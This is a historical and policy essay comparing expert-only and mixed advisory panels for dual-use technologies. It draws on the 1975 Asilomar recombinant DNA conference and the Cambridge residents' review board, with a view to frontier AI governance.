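# Expert-only and mixed advisory bodies for dual-use technologies: their track records and what they imply for frontier AI

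## What are expert-only and mixed advisory bodies, and how can their records be judged?

A dual-use technology is a technology or line of research that can bring large benefits but can also cause serious harm, through misuse or accident. Governments, research funders and scientists often turn to advisory panels for help with these technologies. On an expert-only body, every member is there for their professional knowledge, whether the body covers one science or several fields, including law and ethics. A mixed body also has members who are there because they are laypeople, represent an interest, or would have to live with the results. Panels have advised on genetic engineering since the 1970s, and later on embryos, gene drives and the deliberate cooling of the climate. The question of who should sit on them has come up again for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the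 day.

Early examples of both approaches concerned the same research, on DNA that combines pieces from different organisms. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts how about 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed on terms for resuming experiments they had voluntarily stopped some months before. Eighteen months later the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, appointed nine residents to review such work. James Sullivan, the city manager, explained his choice in the letter announcing the board (City of Cambridge, 1976). He decided against a panel of biologists and geneticists because the issue had reached the city through scientists' disagreement about the hazards, and he thought it "extremely difficult to find knowledgeable scientists who did not have preconceived views". He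 also rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members.

### The technologies

Recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources, dates from the early 1970s. Researchers use it to put a gene from one organism into another, often a bacterium, and manufacturers now use it to make insulin. The early fear was that an altered microbe would escape from a laboratory and cause disease.

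Research open to misuse is a more loosely defined category. Most of the debate has been about research on dangerous microbes, such as experiments that show how a virus could spread more easily between mammals. Such results may help both people who prepare vaccines and someone who wants a weapon.

In embryo research, scientists study human embryos in the laboratory to learn about early development, infertility and disease. Many objections to it concern the moral standing of the embryo, so safer laboratory work would not resolve them. Heritable genome editing, or germline editing, changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm that doctors then use for a pregnancy, so that descendants inherit the change. It might spare a family an inherited disease, but descendants might also inherit any editing errors.

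A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of offspring, so it can spread through a wild population and, as Collins notes, potentially through every population connected to it. Researchers hope to use gene drives against mosquitoes that carry malaria and rodents that eat island birds' eggs.

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back to space to cool the Earth, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. It might lower temperatures quickly, but it would leave the carbon dioxide in place, and its effects on weather would cross borders.

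The same frontier AI model may help a company find flaws in its software and help an attacker find them too. Private firms build most of these models, so an adviser may be advising either a company or a government.

### Who has a seat, and why

Advisory bodies often include lawyers, ethicists, economists and social scientists alongside specialists in the technology. Such a panel is multidisciplinary but still expert-only, although people tend to call it mixed. A philosopher appointed for their knowledge of philosophy is there as an expert, just as a virologist is. *Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes for Health Benefit Package Design*, a guide for committees that advise on which treatments public money should cover, likewise groups ethicists and economists with clinicians as experts, and separates them from members who represent patients, carers or industry. All the committees it examined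 had both experts and representatives, but only four had members for the public or consumers, and two had patient representatives.

Older American figures show a similar pattern. *A seat at the table* (Ard and Natowicz, 2001) classified 72 people who advised the federal government on genetics policy in the early 1990s. Of these, 44% came from academia, 26% from industry, 18% from government and 11% from consumer advocacy. Membership varies widely across advisory committees in general, though. *Fairly Balanced* (Brown, 2008) reports that of 976 US federal committees in 2004, about a third had more than 75% technical members, and another third had no scientist, engineer or doctor.

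Representatives of interests speak for a group such as a firm, a trade union or a conservation organisation. Under US ethics rules, they are expected to bring their group's bias, while experts are expected to exercise independent judgement. Brown considers this a double standard. Scientists have interests too, such as research funding, and a union official may know more about a workplace than any professor. It is also not obvious who represents whom. US law requires committees to be "fairly balanced", but in a 1989 case about a food-safety committee, one judge remarked that everybody in the country consumes food, so any member could count as a consumer representative. Brown proposes thinking of all members as bringing perspectives, meaning the questions and concerns that come with their training or way of life.

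A lay member here means someone with no professional stake or training in the technology under review. Institutions use the word in other ways. NICE, which writes health guidance for England, defines lay members in *What lay members do* as people with personal experience of using care services, including unpaid carers and advocates. Consumer representatives on the panels of the FDA, the US drug regulator, must be able to analyse scientific data and have ties to a consumer or community organisation, according to its *Advisory Committee Membership Types*. Neither definition describes an ordinary citizen with no involvement in the subject, but Evans and Plows argue in *Discriminating Citizens* that a panel sometimes needs such a person. They class seasoned campaigners as experts, because campaigners have studied the subject for years and formed commitments about it, and say the ordinary citizen's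 "chief virtue" is not having been involved.

That argument leads them to the citizens' jury, a group of about 12 to 30 non-specialists who reflect a population, hear evidence for several days and then make recommendations. Experts appear as witnesses, not members. Brown has doubts about this separation. It may protect laypeople from intimidation, but a good facilitator could do that too, and excluding experts encourages a romantic idea of ordinary people's natural wisdom.

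Affected-community members are people who would live with the results, such as patients, laboratory workers or residents near a release site. Cambridge later required the committees that oversaw recombinant DNA work to include laboratory technicians, according to the National Library of Medicine. For gene drives, the US National Academies' *Engaging Communities, Stakeholders, and Publics* (2016) distinguishes three groups. Communities live close enough to a trial to have an immediate interest in it, stakeholders have an interest that does not depend on living nearby, and publics have no direct connection but still have hopes, fears and values. One person can belong to several of these groups.

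Artists are the rarest members. Most would count as laypeople by training, but organisers invite them for what they can make or express, not as a cross-section of the population.

The panel of nine Cambridge residents shows how easily an advisory body can be mislabeled. Sullivan described its members to reporters as laymen, according to Cramer in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, but it was a mixed and fairly well-educated body. It included the city's health commissioner, a doctor with a certificate in infectious diseases, a nurse, a structural engineer and a university specialist in environmental policy, along with a businessman and a nun on a hospital board.

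### Questions of fact and questions of value

Evans and Plows base their scheme on the difference between questions of fact, including ones nobody can answer yet, such as how fast a gene drive will spread through a mosquito population, and questions of value, such as whether anyone should release it. In what they call the technical phase of a decision, the aim is reliable knowledge, and participation should be widened by bringing in more kinds of expert, with or without degrees. In the political phase, the aim is to decide what to do in the light of that knowledge and its gaps. Citizens have standing as citizens in this phase, and experts supply evidence and arguments. If Evans and Plows are right, no membership is best for every purpose, because a layperson's hunch about how a virus spreads deserves no special weight, and neither does a virologist's opinion on how much risk the neighbours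 should bear.

Real questions tend to involve both estimates and value judgements. A panel that declares a risk acceptable has both estimated the risk and made a value judgement about it. Brown criticises a US court for overlooking this when it described scientific peer review as "politically neutral and technocratic" and saw no need for mine managers on a committee that reviewed research on diesel exhaust in mines.

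People without credentials can also know relevant facts. The National Academies chapter describes a scheme in Kenya that handed out insecticide-treated bed nets against malaria. The technology was sound, but the nets were white, like local burial shrouds, and people did not use them. Nets of another colour did much better. Any resident could have warned the planners about the colour, a fact that affected whether the intervention would work.

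### Advising, deciding and consenting

Advisory bodies usually make recommendations and leave the decision to someone else. The U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023) limits federal panels to an "advisory only" role and leaves decisions to the responsible official or agency. Similarly, in Cambridge the residents reported and the elected council voted their proposals into law, as Dalton describes in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. So a panel can give excellent advice that nobody follows, and a poor panel can get credit for a decision that politicians had already made.

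In medical research, consent is an individual's permission for something that would otherwise violate that person's rights, such as being given an experimental drug. Kolopack, Lavery and colleagues (2017), in *Informed consent in field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes*, argue that, contrary to a common assumption, a release of modified mosquitoes does not require this permission from everyone nearby. Residents become research subjects when researchers take their blood, survey them or record their homes as data points, they argue, and not just by living near the release. *Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research* describes a practical difficulty as well: a resident cannot opt out of a mosquito population as a patient can opt out of a drug trial. The community has to decide as a whole, and existing guidelines do not clearly explain how.

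Indigenous peoples and local communities have a stronger claim to consent. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and Indigenous peoples' organisations, adopted a synthetic biology policy that acknowledges these communities' right "to agree or not agree" at every stage (IUCN, 2025). The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* decision asks governments to seek or obtain such consent, or "approval and involvement", before a gene drive release, but only "where appropriate".

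A mosquito release in Vietnam treated these tasks as separate steps. The mosquitoes carried the bacterium *Wolbachia*, not a gene drive. *Environmental factors influence the local establishment of Wolbachia in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes* reports that 370 households signed consent forms, 828 people at ten community meetings gave verbal approval, a community reference group offered feedback, and the local authority then gave final written approval. No household or participant refused, though the figures cannot show how free they felt to do so. The procedure did not substitute one step for another, which matters because a resident who sits on a panel can speak there but cannot consent on behalf of neighbors.

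### Four tests

Whether a panel judged a risk accurately is the most natural question to ask and often the hardest to answer. If a panel warns of a danger, imposes precautions and no harm follows, either the danger was small or the precautions worked. A fair assessment compares the panel's judgement with what its members could have known at the time. If they warned of a one-in-ten chance of harm in any given year, nine years out of ten without harm would be consistent with that warning.

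A body's influence is what researchers, funders and governments did differently because of its advice. Adoption of a recommendation is alone only weak evidence of influence, since officials sometimes commission the advice they want.

Durability is how long guidance stays in force or in use, and whether it survives new evidence, a scandal or a change of government. It doesn't prove quality, because a bad rule can last when nobody has a reason to challenge it, or when the technology has not yet advanced far enough for the rule to constrain it. A strict rule may also have a good record despite being short-lived, if regulators relax it as reassuring evidence comes in.

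Legitimacy is whether the people whom guidance binds or affects have good reason to accept it, and whether they do accept it. The two can differ, because people sometimes accept bad processes that favour them and reject decent ones that do not. In studying the European Union, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which rests on people's participation and representation, from output legitimacy, which rests on how well the resulting policies solve problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds throughput legitimacy, which rests on whether the process is accountable, transparent, efficient and open to consultation. For a panel, the three concern who took part, what it produced and how the process ran in between. The scheme fits panels only loosely, because they have no electorate, but it explains how a body with a varied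 membership can lose trust by meeting in secret, and how an expert-only body can earn some by publishing its reasons and being right. The Harvard Crimson reported that a supporter and an opponent of recombinant DNA research both praised the Cambridge board's work, and they were mainly endorsing its throughput.

Under these tests, neither stopping a project nor letting it go ahead counts as a success in itself. A moratorium (an agreed or imposed pause) on a harmless experiment sacrifices its benefits, and if the experiment would have led to a cure for malaria, people die as a result. Halting a reckless experiment is a real achievement. Whether a moratorium was justified depends on how risky the experiment was, and often nobody finds out because it never took place.

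### Why the comparison is hard

Asilomar and Cambridge differed in task, timing and legal force as well as membership, so if one set of rules had lasted longer than the other, membership would be only one of several possible explanations. The biologists at Asilomar had to find terms on which a whole field could resume work, while the Cambridge residents had to say whether research at one level of laboratory containment might harm public health in one city. The residents also started later and had a detailed text to amend, because the City of Cambridge instructed them by letter to review federal guidelines that the National Institutes of Health had released six weeks before. Asilomar produced a voluntary agreement among scientists, while the Cambridge proposals became a local law.

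Officials also don't choose between expert-only and mixed bodies at random. Sullivan turned to residents because the scientists were already quarrelling in public. If other officials do the same, mixed bodies will get the angriest disputes, and a simple tally of results will make them look worse than they are. Mixed bodies can also look better than they are if officials consult laypeople only on minor matters.

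The well-known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. There are perhaps a dozen, whereas the US federal government alone maintained 976 committees in 2004. Historians write about panels that caused controversy or produced a famous rule. Committees that quickly gave sensible advice and disbanded leave little trace, as do those that everyone ignored.

Evidence from inside a case can avoid some of these problems, for example when records show that a particular member changed a particular recommendation. Occasionally two groups consider the same question in the same country at the same time. Britain's 2003 public debate on genetically modified crops, which Evans and Plows describe, included about 670 open meetings, most of which drew people who already cared about the subject. The organisers also recruited 77 people to fit a demographic profile and put them in ten discussion groups. Their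 views differed from those of the people who had chosen to attend the open meetings. But both groups were non-specialists, so the comparison does not show what either would have added to a panel of scientists.

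## How well did the scientists at Asilomar handle recombinant DNA?

Molecular biologists themselves raised the alarm about recombinant DNA. In the spring of 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He then planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and on 28 June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, called Berg to object. Pollack feared that the bacteria might carry tumour genes into people, and later spoke of a "pre-Hiroshima condition", as Fredrickson recounts. According to Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Berg dismissed the worry at first, but talked it over with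 colleagues and gave up the *E. coli* step a few months later.

The problem spread beyond one laboratory in June 1973, when Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, told a conference about an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends wherever it cuts DNA. Researchers could use it to join DNA from almost any two organisms. Participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. Other laboratories were already requesting plasmids, the small loops of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria, and some planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had abandoned. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled in Time's *Doomsday*.

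In July 1974 eleven scientists, including Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen, signed a public letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They conceded that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

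Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine the whole field observed the pause. Scientists probably complied partly because the pause covered only two types of work, a meeting to review it was a few months away, and several of the people asking for it were giving up experiments of their own. But the signatures make the group look more united than it was. By one account that Fredrickson cites, Cohen discovered that no plasmid experts had been at the planning meeting and threatened to write a separate letter, and Berg then invited him to sign the group's letter.

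### Who was in the room

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* lists 155 participants in February 1975: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organizers said they had limited attendance to get a frank and searching analysis of the risks. Berg settled the final list of invitees, which included people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, people who could help assess its hazards, and people the session chairmen had picked.

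Four of the Americans were lawyers. One of them, Dworkin, estimated in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978) that scientists outnumbered policy experts by about 35 to one. Even with the lawyers, Asilomar was an expert-only body, and its expertise was narrow. Ephraim Anderson, a British authority on intestinal infections, asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little. Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris later regretted that no ecologists had attended.

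The specialists disagreed. The working group on animal viruses first proposed that existing precautions for tumour viruses would be enough for most experiments. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, wrote a minority report alone, asking colleagues to wait for safer vectors, the plasmids or viruses that carry DNA into a cell. A day later the group produced a unanimous revised proposal that moved towards Lewis's position.

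The organisers scheduled policy discussion for a short slot on Monday and for Wednesday evening. Dworkin recalls that when participants raised policy questions at other times, the chair ignored them or ruled them out of order. On Wednesday Alexander Capron, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, criticised the scientists for avoiding the policy issues they had come to settle, and told them that public bodies would insist on having a say. Dworkin warned them that they might have to pay damages if their work injured anyone, which shocked them, though it would have been obvious to any lawyer. He advised them to err on the side of overregulating themselves if they wanted to avoid outside control. The organisers drafted the conference statement that night, and in the morning several of them told Dworkin that the legal session had had a major impact on it. A few outsiders therefore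 seem to have made the statement more cautious in a single evening, mainly by telling the scientists about their own legal liability.

The journalists had less effect on the text. They agreed not to file stories until the meeting ended, and most of their coverage was respectful. Dworkin counts public attention among the pressures to reach agreement, along with the deadline and the scientists' wish to get back to work.

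On Thursday the participants received the draft at 8.30 and had to finish by noon. People proposed amendments faster than others could write them down. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, complained that the organisers were railroading the group. In the final show of hands only four or five people voted against, including Lederberg, Cohen and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the pause to end without such detailed restrictions. There was less agreement than the vote suggests. Anderson, a fierce critic of the meeting, told Fredrickson years later that he had voted in favour because he hadn't had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative.

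### How the containment scheme worked

The agreement rested on one principle, that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk. They ruled out a few for the time being, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make a harmful product.

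The new NIH committee met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules. It then spent most of 1975 drafting full guidelines. Fredrickson, who had become NIH director, presented the draft to a meeting of scientists and public representatives in February 1976 and issued the final version that June. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the two kinds of barrier that the guidelines combined.

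Physical containment had four levels, from P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory followed the normal practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations, and P3 required an inward flow of air through the whole laboratory to keep microbes from drifting out. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets, behind further barriers such as airlocks and showers.

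Biological containment meant using organisms that would die if they escaped. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, championed the idea at Asilomar, where a group of participants worked on designing a safer virus for carrying genes. The lowest level of biological containment, EK1, allowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, known as K-12, which rarely settles in the human bowel. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the strain so that no more than about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, they also had to confirm its weakness in animal tests.

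Neither barrier was enough on its own. A millilitre of dense culture can hold about a billion bacteria, so even with an EK2 strain, about ten might survive a spill. A ten-litre spill would leave about 100,000 survivors, which helps explain the worry about large volumes.

In a "shotgun" experiment, researchers chop up all of an animal's DNA and put random fragments into *E. coli* without knowing what they contain. DNA from a warm-blooded animal is more likely than a frog's to harbour a virus that can infect people. The scientists at Asilomar therefore assigned shotgun experiments with mammal or bird DNA to moderate-risk laboratories and weakened hosts, while frog DNA needed only low-risk containment and the safest host available. The NIH committee proposed stricter rules for some experiments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research* (1976) summarised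 the proposals as requiring P3 physical containment and EK2 biological containment for mammal DNA, and P4 physical containment for DNA from monkeys and other primates.

### What the organisers left off the agenda

The programme covered the ecology of gut bacteria and their plasmids, the use of plasmids for cloning, animal viruses, DNA from higher organisms, and ethical and legal concerns. It had no session on biological weapons or on the genetic alteration of people.

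People were already discussing both subjects at the time. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons, came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting. Cobb notes that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist and campaigner against biological weapons who could have explained the threat, was absent. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* reports that the public often saw recombinant DNA as a step towards the human engineering that writers had imagined in the 1960s.

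Berg later said that the organisers had too little time for these subjects and thought the alteration of people too remote to discuss usefully in 1975. He had also seen ethics dominate a discussion at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, where about 80 people argued until midnight about the ethics of genetic engineering and he hardly got a chance to talk about health hazards. Separating the subjects also made practical sense, because airlocks and feeble bacteria protect people against accidents but do not stop a government that wants a weapon or settle whether doctors should change a patient's genes. The weapons question still received some attention. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US arms control agency assured David Baltimore, one of the organisers, that the treaty covered recombinant DNA.

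The other motive was more self-interested. In a remark that *Trust in Science* quotes, Berg later wrote that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Molecular biologists could expect to lead a meeting about laboratory safety. The alteration of people also came sooner than the organisers expected. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without authorisation to try to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease.

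### Did they overestimate the danger?

The scientists at Asilomar overestimated the danger of recombinant DNA, at least in *E. coli* K-12, the organism they mostly used. By 1983, Talbot wrote, researchers in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones over ten years, and nobody had demonstrated a hazard. That record alone could mean that the precautions worked. Stronger evidence that the danger was overestimated came from a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where experts agreed that K-12 is harmless and that adding recombinant DNA cannot turn it into a cause of disease.

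It is harder to say whether the scientists should have known this in 1975. Anderson and another British scientist presented experiments at Asilomar that suggested K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria. One working group had also calculated how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for people to absorb the figures. More specialists in infectious disease might have made sure people absorbed them. But Stanley Falkow, who knew as much about gut bacteria as anyone there, thought a plasmid could greatly affect K-12's survival in the intestine and called this kind of evidence one of the most cogent arguments for potential hazard.

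In April 1976 the Federation of American Scientists described three camps of equally informed biologists, who thought the proposed NIH rules too strict, about right, or too lax. One anonymous laboratory group argued that harm would require a long chain of unlikely events. A stray gene would have to enter a human cell, survive the cell's enzymes, insert itself into the cell's DNA and then do damage, and even then it would probably harm only one cell. The group called it "unconscionable" to delay research over that risk. The most cautious camp objected to any use of a gut bacterium and wanted scientists to spend several years working on a host from an obscure habitat instead.

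Part of this quarrel was about values, which knowledge of molecular biology doesn't settle. One biochemist put the chance of creating a disease-causing organism at one in 100 million and thought that far too remote to justify stringent rules. The Federation replied that an epidemic might kill between one and 50 million people, and that the public worries about catastrophes more than their average toll would suggest. At the upper figure, a one-in-100-million chance amounts to an average loss of half a life. That sounds negligible to someone who judges risks by their average toll, but it may not to someone who could be among the 50 million.

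LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee together delayed recombinant DNA research by two or three years at most. He thinks accepting that delay was prudent, given what people knew at the time. Fredrickson adds in the memoir that the restrictions also made it harder to find out how large the risks were, because they limited the experiments that could have answered the question.

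### Who followed the rules, and for how long

Asilomar's influence on what scientists did is clearest in the pause, when American researchers gave up experiments even though they faced no penalty for continuing. In France, the government imposed a similar pause through its reviews of research grants.

Scientists might have adopted the containment principle without Asilomar. A British working party under Lord Ashby reported to Parliament in January 1975, a few weeks before the meeting, that precautions must match the estimated risk. Brenner belonged to both groups. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) also credits the European Molecular Biology Organization with a key role in the guidelines on both sides of the ocean. Similar experts were reaching similar conclusions in several places, and Asilomar gave them an international agreement.

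After June 1976, much of the pressure to follow the NIH guidelines came from funding. The NIH funded most American research on recombinant DNA and could withhold support from anyone who broke the guidelines, a power it used against Cline. Congress never extended the guidelines to industry, although by 1983 some 51 firms had voluntarily registered their safety committees with the NIH. High compliance is therefore weak evidence of how much scientists trusted the people who wrote the guidelines.

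The NIH did not substantially relax its strict 1976 guidelines until December 1978, when it lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted some completely. It then revised the rules about every three months, and by about 1982 it had handed most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. This counts in Asilomar's favour, because Berg and colleagues had written in 1975 that protection should be greater at the beginning and change with the evidence. But the NIH was slow to start loosening the rules. Walters blames the 1976 guidelines, which had no clear procedure for revision, so any proposal to relax them could look like an attempt to break them. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, an Asilomar organiser and one of the first scientists to urge caution, was complaining that the rules were not loosening fast enough. In 1980 and 1981 some of the organisers supported making the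 remaining mandatory rules voluntary.

### The dispute over self-regulation

Many people outside molecular biology did not consider the matter settled. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA and heard more than 100 witnesses, though none of the bills reached the floor of either house. Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended P3 and P4 research for some months. Cambridge, at least five other towns, and the states of New York and Maryland made the NIH guidelines compulsory in some form. Fredrickson, the NIH director, estimated that the subject took up at least half of his working time between 1976 and 1978. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the local laws around Boston helped the biotechnology industry to operate there.

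Before the Asilomar meeting was over, Science for the People, a group of left-leaning scientists, sent an open letter calling for public participation and a longer pause. The organisers distributed the letter but held no formal discussion of it. They had invited at least one signer, the Harvard geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, but he did not attend. Dworkin thinks staying away was shrewd, because opponents who attended and lost would have given the result their moral authority.

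The historian Sheldon Krimsky later criticised the choice of participants, the unclear decision-making, the limits on what people could discuss, the lack of public participation and the control of dissent. He suggested that the organisers could have sought nominations from infectious-disease bodies, environmental groups and workplace-safety organisations, though he admitted that they might then have lost control of the issues. Most of those nominees would have been experts too, so his remedy was largely a wider expert body.

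Other critics object more to Asilomar's reputation than to its rules. In *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology), the science and democracy scholar Sheila Jasanoff and her co-authors Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha reject "Asilomar-in-memory" as a model for gene editing. They want public deliberation to begin with the kind of future a technology is meant to bring about, which scientists have usually decided before they ask whether an experiment is safe. In *Taking responsibility*, written for the meeting's fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation. If he is right, the meeting's most lasting product is a precedent for letting researchers define the problem.

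The scientists had interests to protect. Dworkin heard them say repeatedly that they must avoid outside control. Stanford filed for a patent on basic recombinant DNA techniques in November 1974, during the pause, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that Berg already knew of the effort. Still, if the scientists had only wanted to protect their work, they could have kept quiet about the hazards. Instead they stopped experiments, admitted reporters and wrote rules that proved too strict. Dworkin, who calls the meeting an "ultimately unsatisfactory" model, doubts that any organiser was better off for having spoken up. Berg argues that the early caution and a common set of rules let the research move ahead safely and reassured the public.

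The organisers feared that public debate would lead to crippling restrictions. The debate took place anyway, in Congress and in town halls, and the NIH soon added members from outside the sciences to its committee, but the crippling restrictions did not follow. This is only partial evidence that the fear was misplaced. Berg could reply that Asilomar had already calmed people by then, and nobody can rule that out, because we can't observe what would have happened without Asilomar.

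## What changed when laypeople helped to review recombinant DNA?

The public debate that the Asilomar organisers had hoped to avoid came to Cambridge, Massachusetts, because Harvard University wanted to renovate some rooms for a P3 laboratory, which has the second-highest level of physical containment. In February 1976 Harvard put a notice in the classified advertisements of a local newspaper, inviting residents to a meeting about new space for research on animal cells, viruses and plasmids. According to Scheffler, the notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected to the laboratory, and in June a weekly paper ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard". The story reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought Harvard for years.

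The city council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July. Councillors wanted to know whether the risk was zero, and scientists answered with probabilities, which laypeople disliked, according to Cambridge Day (2026). At the second hearing the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" pause on experiments at the P3 and P4 levels and agreed to set up a review board. Work at lower containment levels continued. In Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), the group's Boston members objected that many scientists thought this work just as dangerous, and that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers on both sides.

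### The residents' inquiry

James Sullivan, the city manager, filled the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board with nine residents rather than biologists or members of rival camps. In a letter in the City of Cambridge records, he gave a further reason for excluding biologists, the problem of scientists with "a self interest in experimentation controlling the experimentation". The board was to consider only the health risks of P3 research, but it could hire consultants with Sullivan's approval, ask the safety committees at Harvard and MIT for reports, examine laboratory plans and take questions from residents.

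Sullivan only partly succeeded in finding neutral people. One member, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, later criticized Asilomar, and Scheffler describes him as aligned with Science for the People. The first chairman, Francis Comunale, was the city's acting health commissioner, the official the board was supposed to advise. According to Park and Thacher's 1977 article *Dealing With Experts*, in the magazine Science for the People, he gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, took over as chairman of the board, which now had eight members.

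Over more than four months the members heard 75 hours of testimony, some of it behind closed doors, from NIH officials, well-known advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and critics. They modelled themselves on a court, and Scheffler reports that they wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". This was a lower standard than the zero risk that councillors had demanded, because it allowed for doubts that seemed far-fetched. All the members helped to define the issues that remained unresolved.

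Krimsky later wrote that the board had noticed how few measurements supported many of the assurances it heard. Scientists argued from analogy or evolutionary theory, or extrapolated from a few results, and some board members doubted that results from tests under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory. Krimsky was praising his own board, but Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that the Harvard biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, also said the board had educated itself well and "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had not been at Asilomar, supported the research and was impressed too. Wald's praise counts for more because the board had just decided against him.

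The residents had unusual help from a dissenting minority of local scientists, who challenged what Harvard, MIT and the NIH told the board. Park and Thacher give these scientists much of the credit. A town without dissenting experts nearby would have found it harder to test the institutions' assurances. Park and Thacher also doubted that other cities could count on a selection like Sullivan's, since it depended on the outlook of whoever did the choosing.

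### What the residents added to the federal rules

In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. Researchers would have to use bacteria weakened to at least the EK2 level in every P3 experiment. Institutions would have to strengthen their safety committees and monitor whether altered organisms escaped. The conditions also included local health studies and a new city committee to oversee all the work. The board also asked the federal government to extend its guidelines to industry and to keep a register of laboratory workers. Krimsky explained that some hazards might take years to appear, and that nobody could trace them without a register.

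The following month the council voted down Vellucci's amendment for a complete ban and then adopted the board's proposals unanimously. Vellucci voted for them too, but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. Barbara Ackermann, the councillor who steered the proposals through, thought a ban would be futile. She told Dalton that if scientists could not do the research in their laboratories, they would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb.

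The ordinance also prohibited P4 work, and some researchers were furious. David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, complained to MIT's provost that the city forbade experiments that the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who feared delay, carried out important cloning experiments at Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare research centre. Melvin Chalfen, the new health commissioner, admitted that many biologists felt at a disadvantage, but replied that if no suitably safe organisms existed, scientists had a reason to create them. The pause had barely delayed Harvard, whose P3 laboratory would not be ready until May or June 1977, but MIT had laboratories ready and lost several months.

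The board's own contribution was the extra conditions, since Harvard and MIT would have had to follow the NIH guidelines anyway to keep their federal funding. The residents did not invent most of these conditions, but the board helped to write into law demands that dissenting scientists and laboratory staff were already making. Hayes said that the EK2 rule came from a University of Michigan study, and that board members adopted it because they expected the NIH to move some P4 experiments down to P3. In the spring of 1976 Science for the People had surveyed 150 technicians, students and others at MIT and drawn attention to poor training, the lack of occupational health services and the absence of anyone to enforce safety rules. The ordinance that resulted from the board's work required safety training and put technicians on the institutions' committees.

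The board's members thought their background had made this easier. They wrote in their report that the "empathy factor", meaning sympathy for institutions that might lose money or researchers, had never entered the deliberations. Its absence helps if scientists would otherwise go easy on their colleagues, but it is also a weakness, because somebody ought to weigh the loss of research time. The EK2 rule probably added little safety in return for that loss. Meselson thought the board's rules strict enough for P4 experiments, and the Falmouth workshop that June undercut the case for requiring weakened bacteria. So the residents overestimated the danger, as the scientists at Asilomar had, and added an extra margin of caution.

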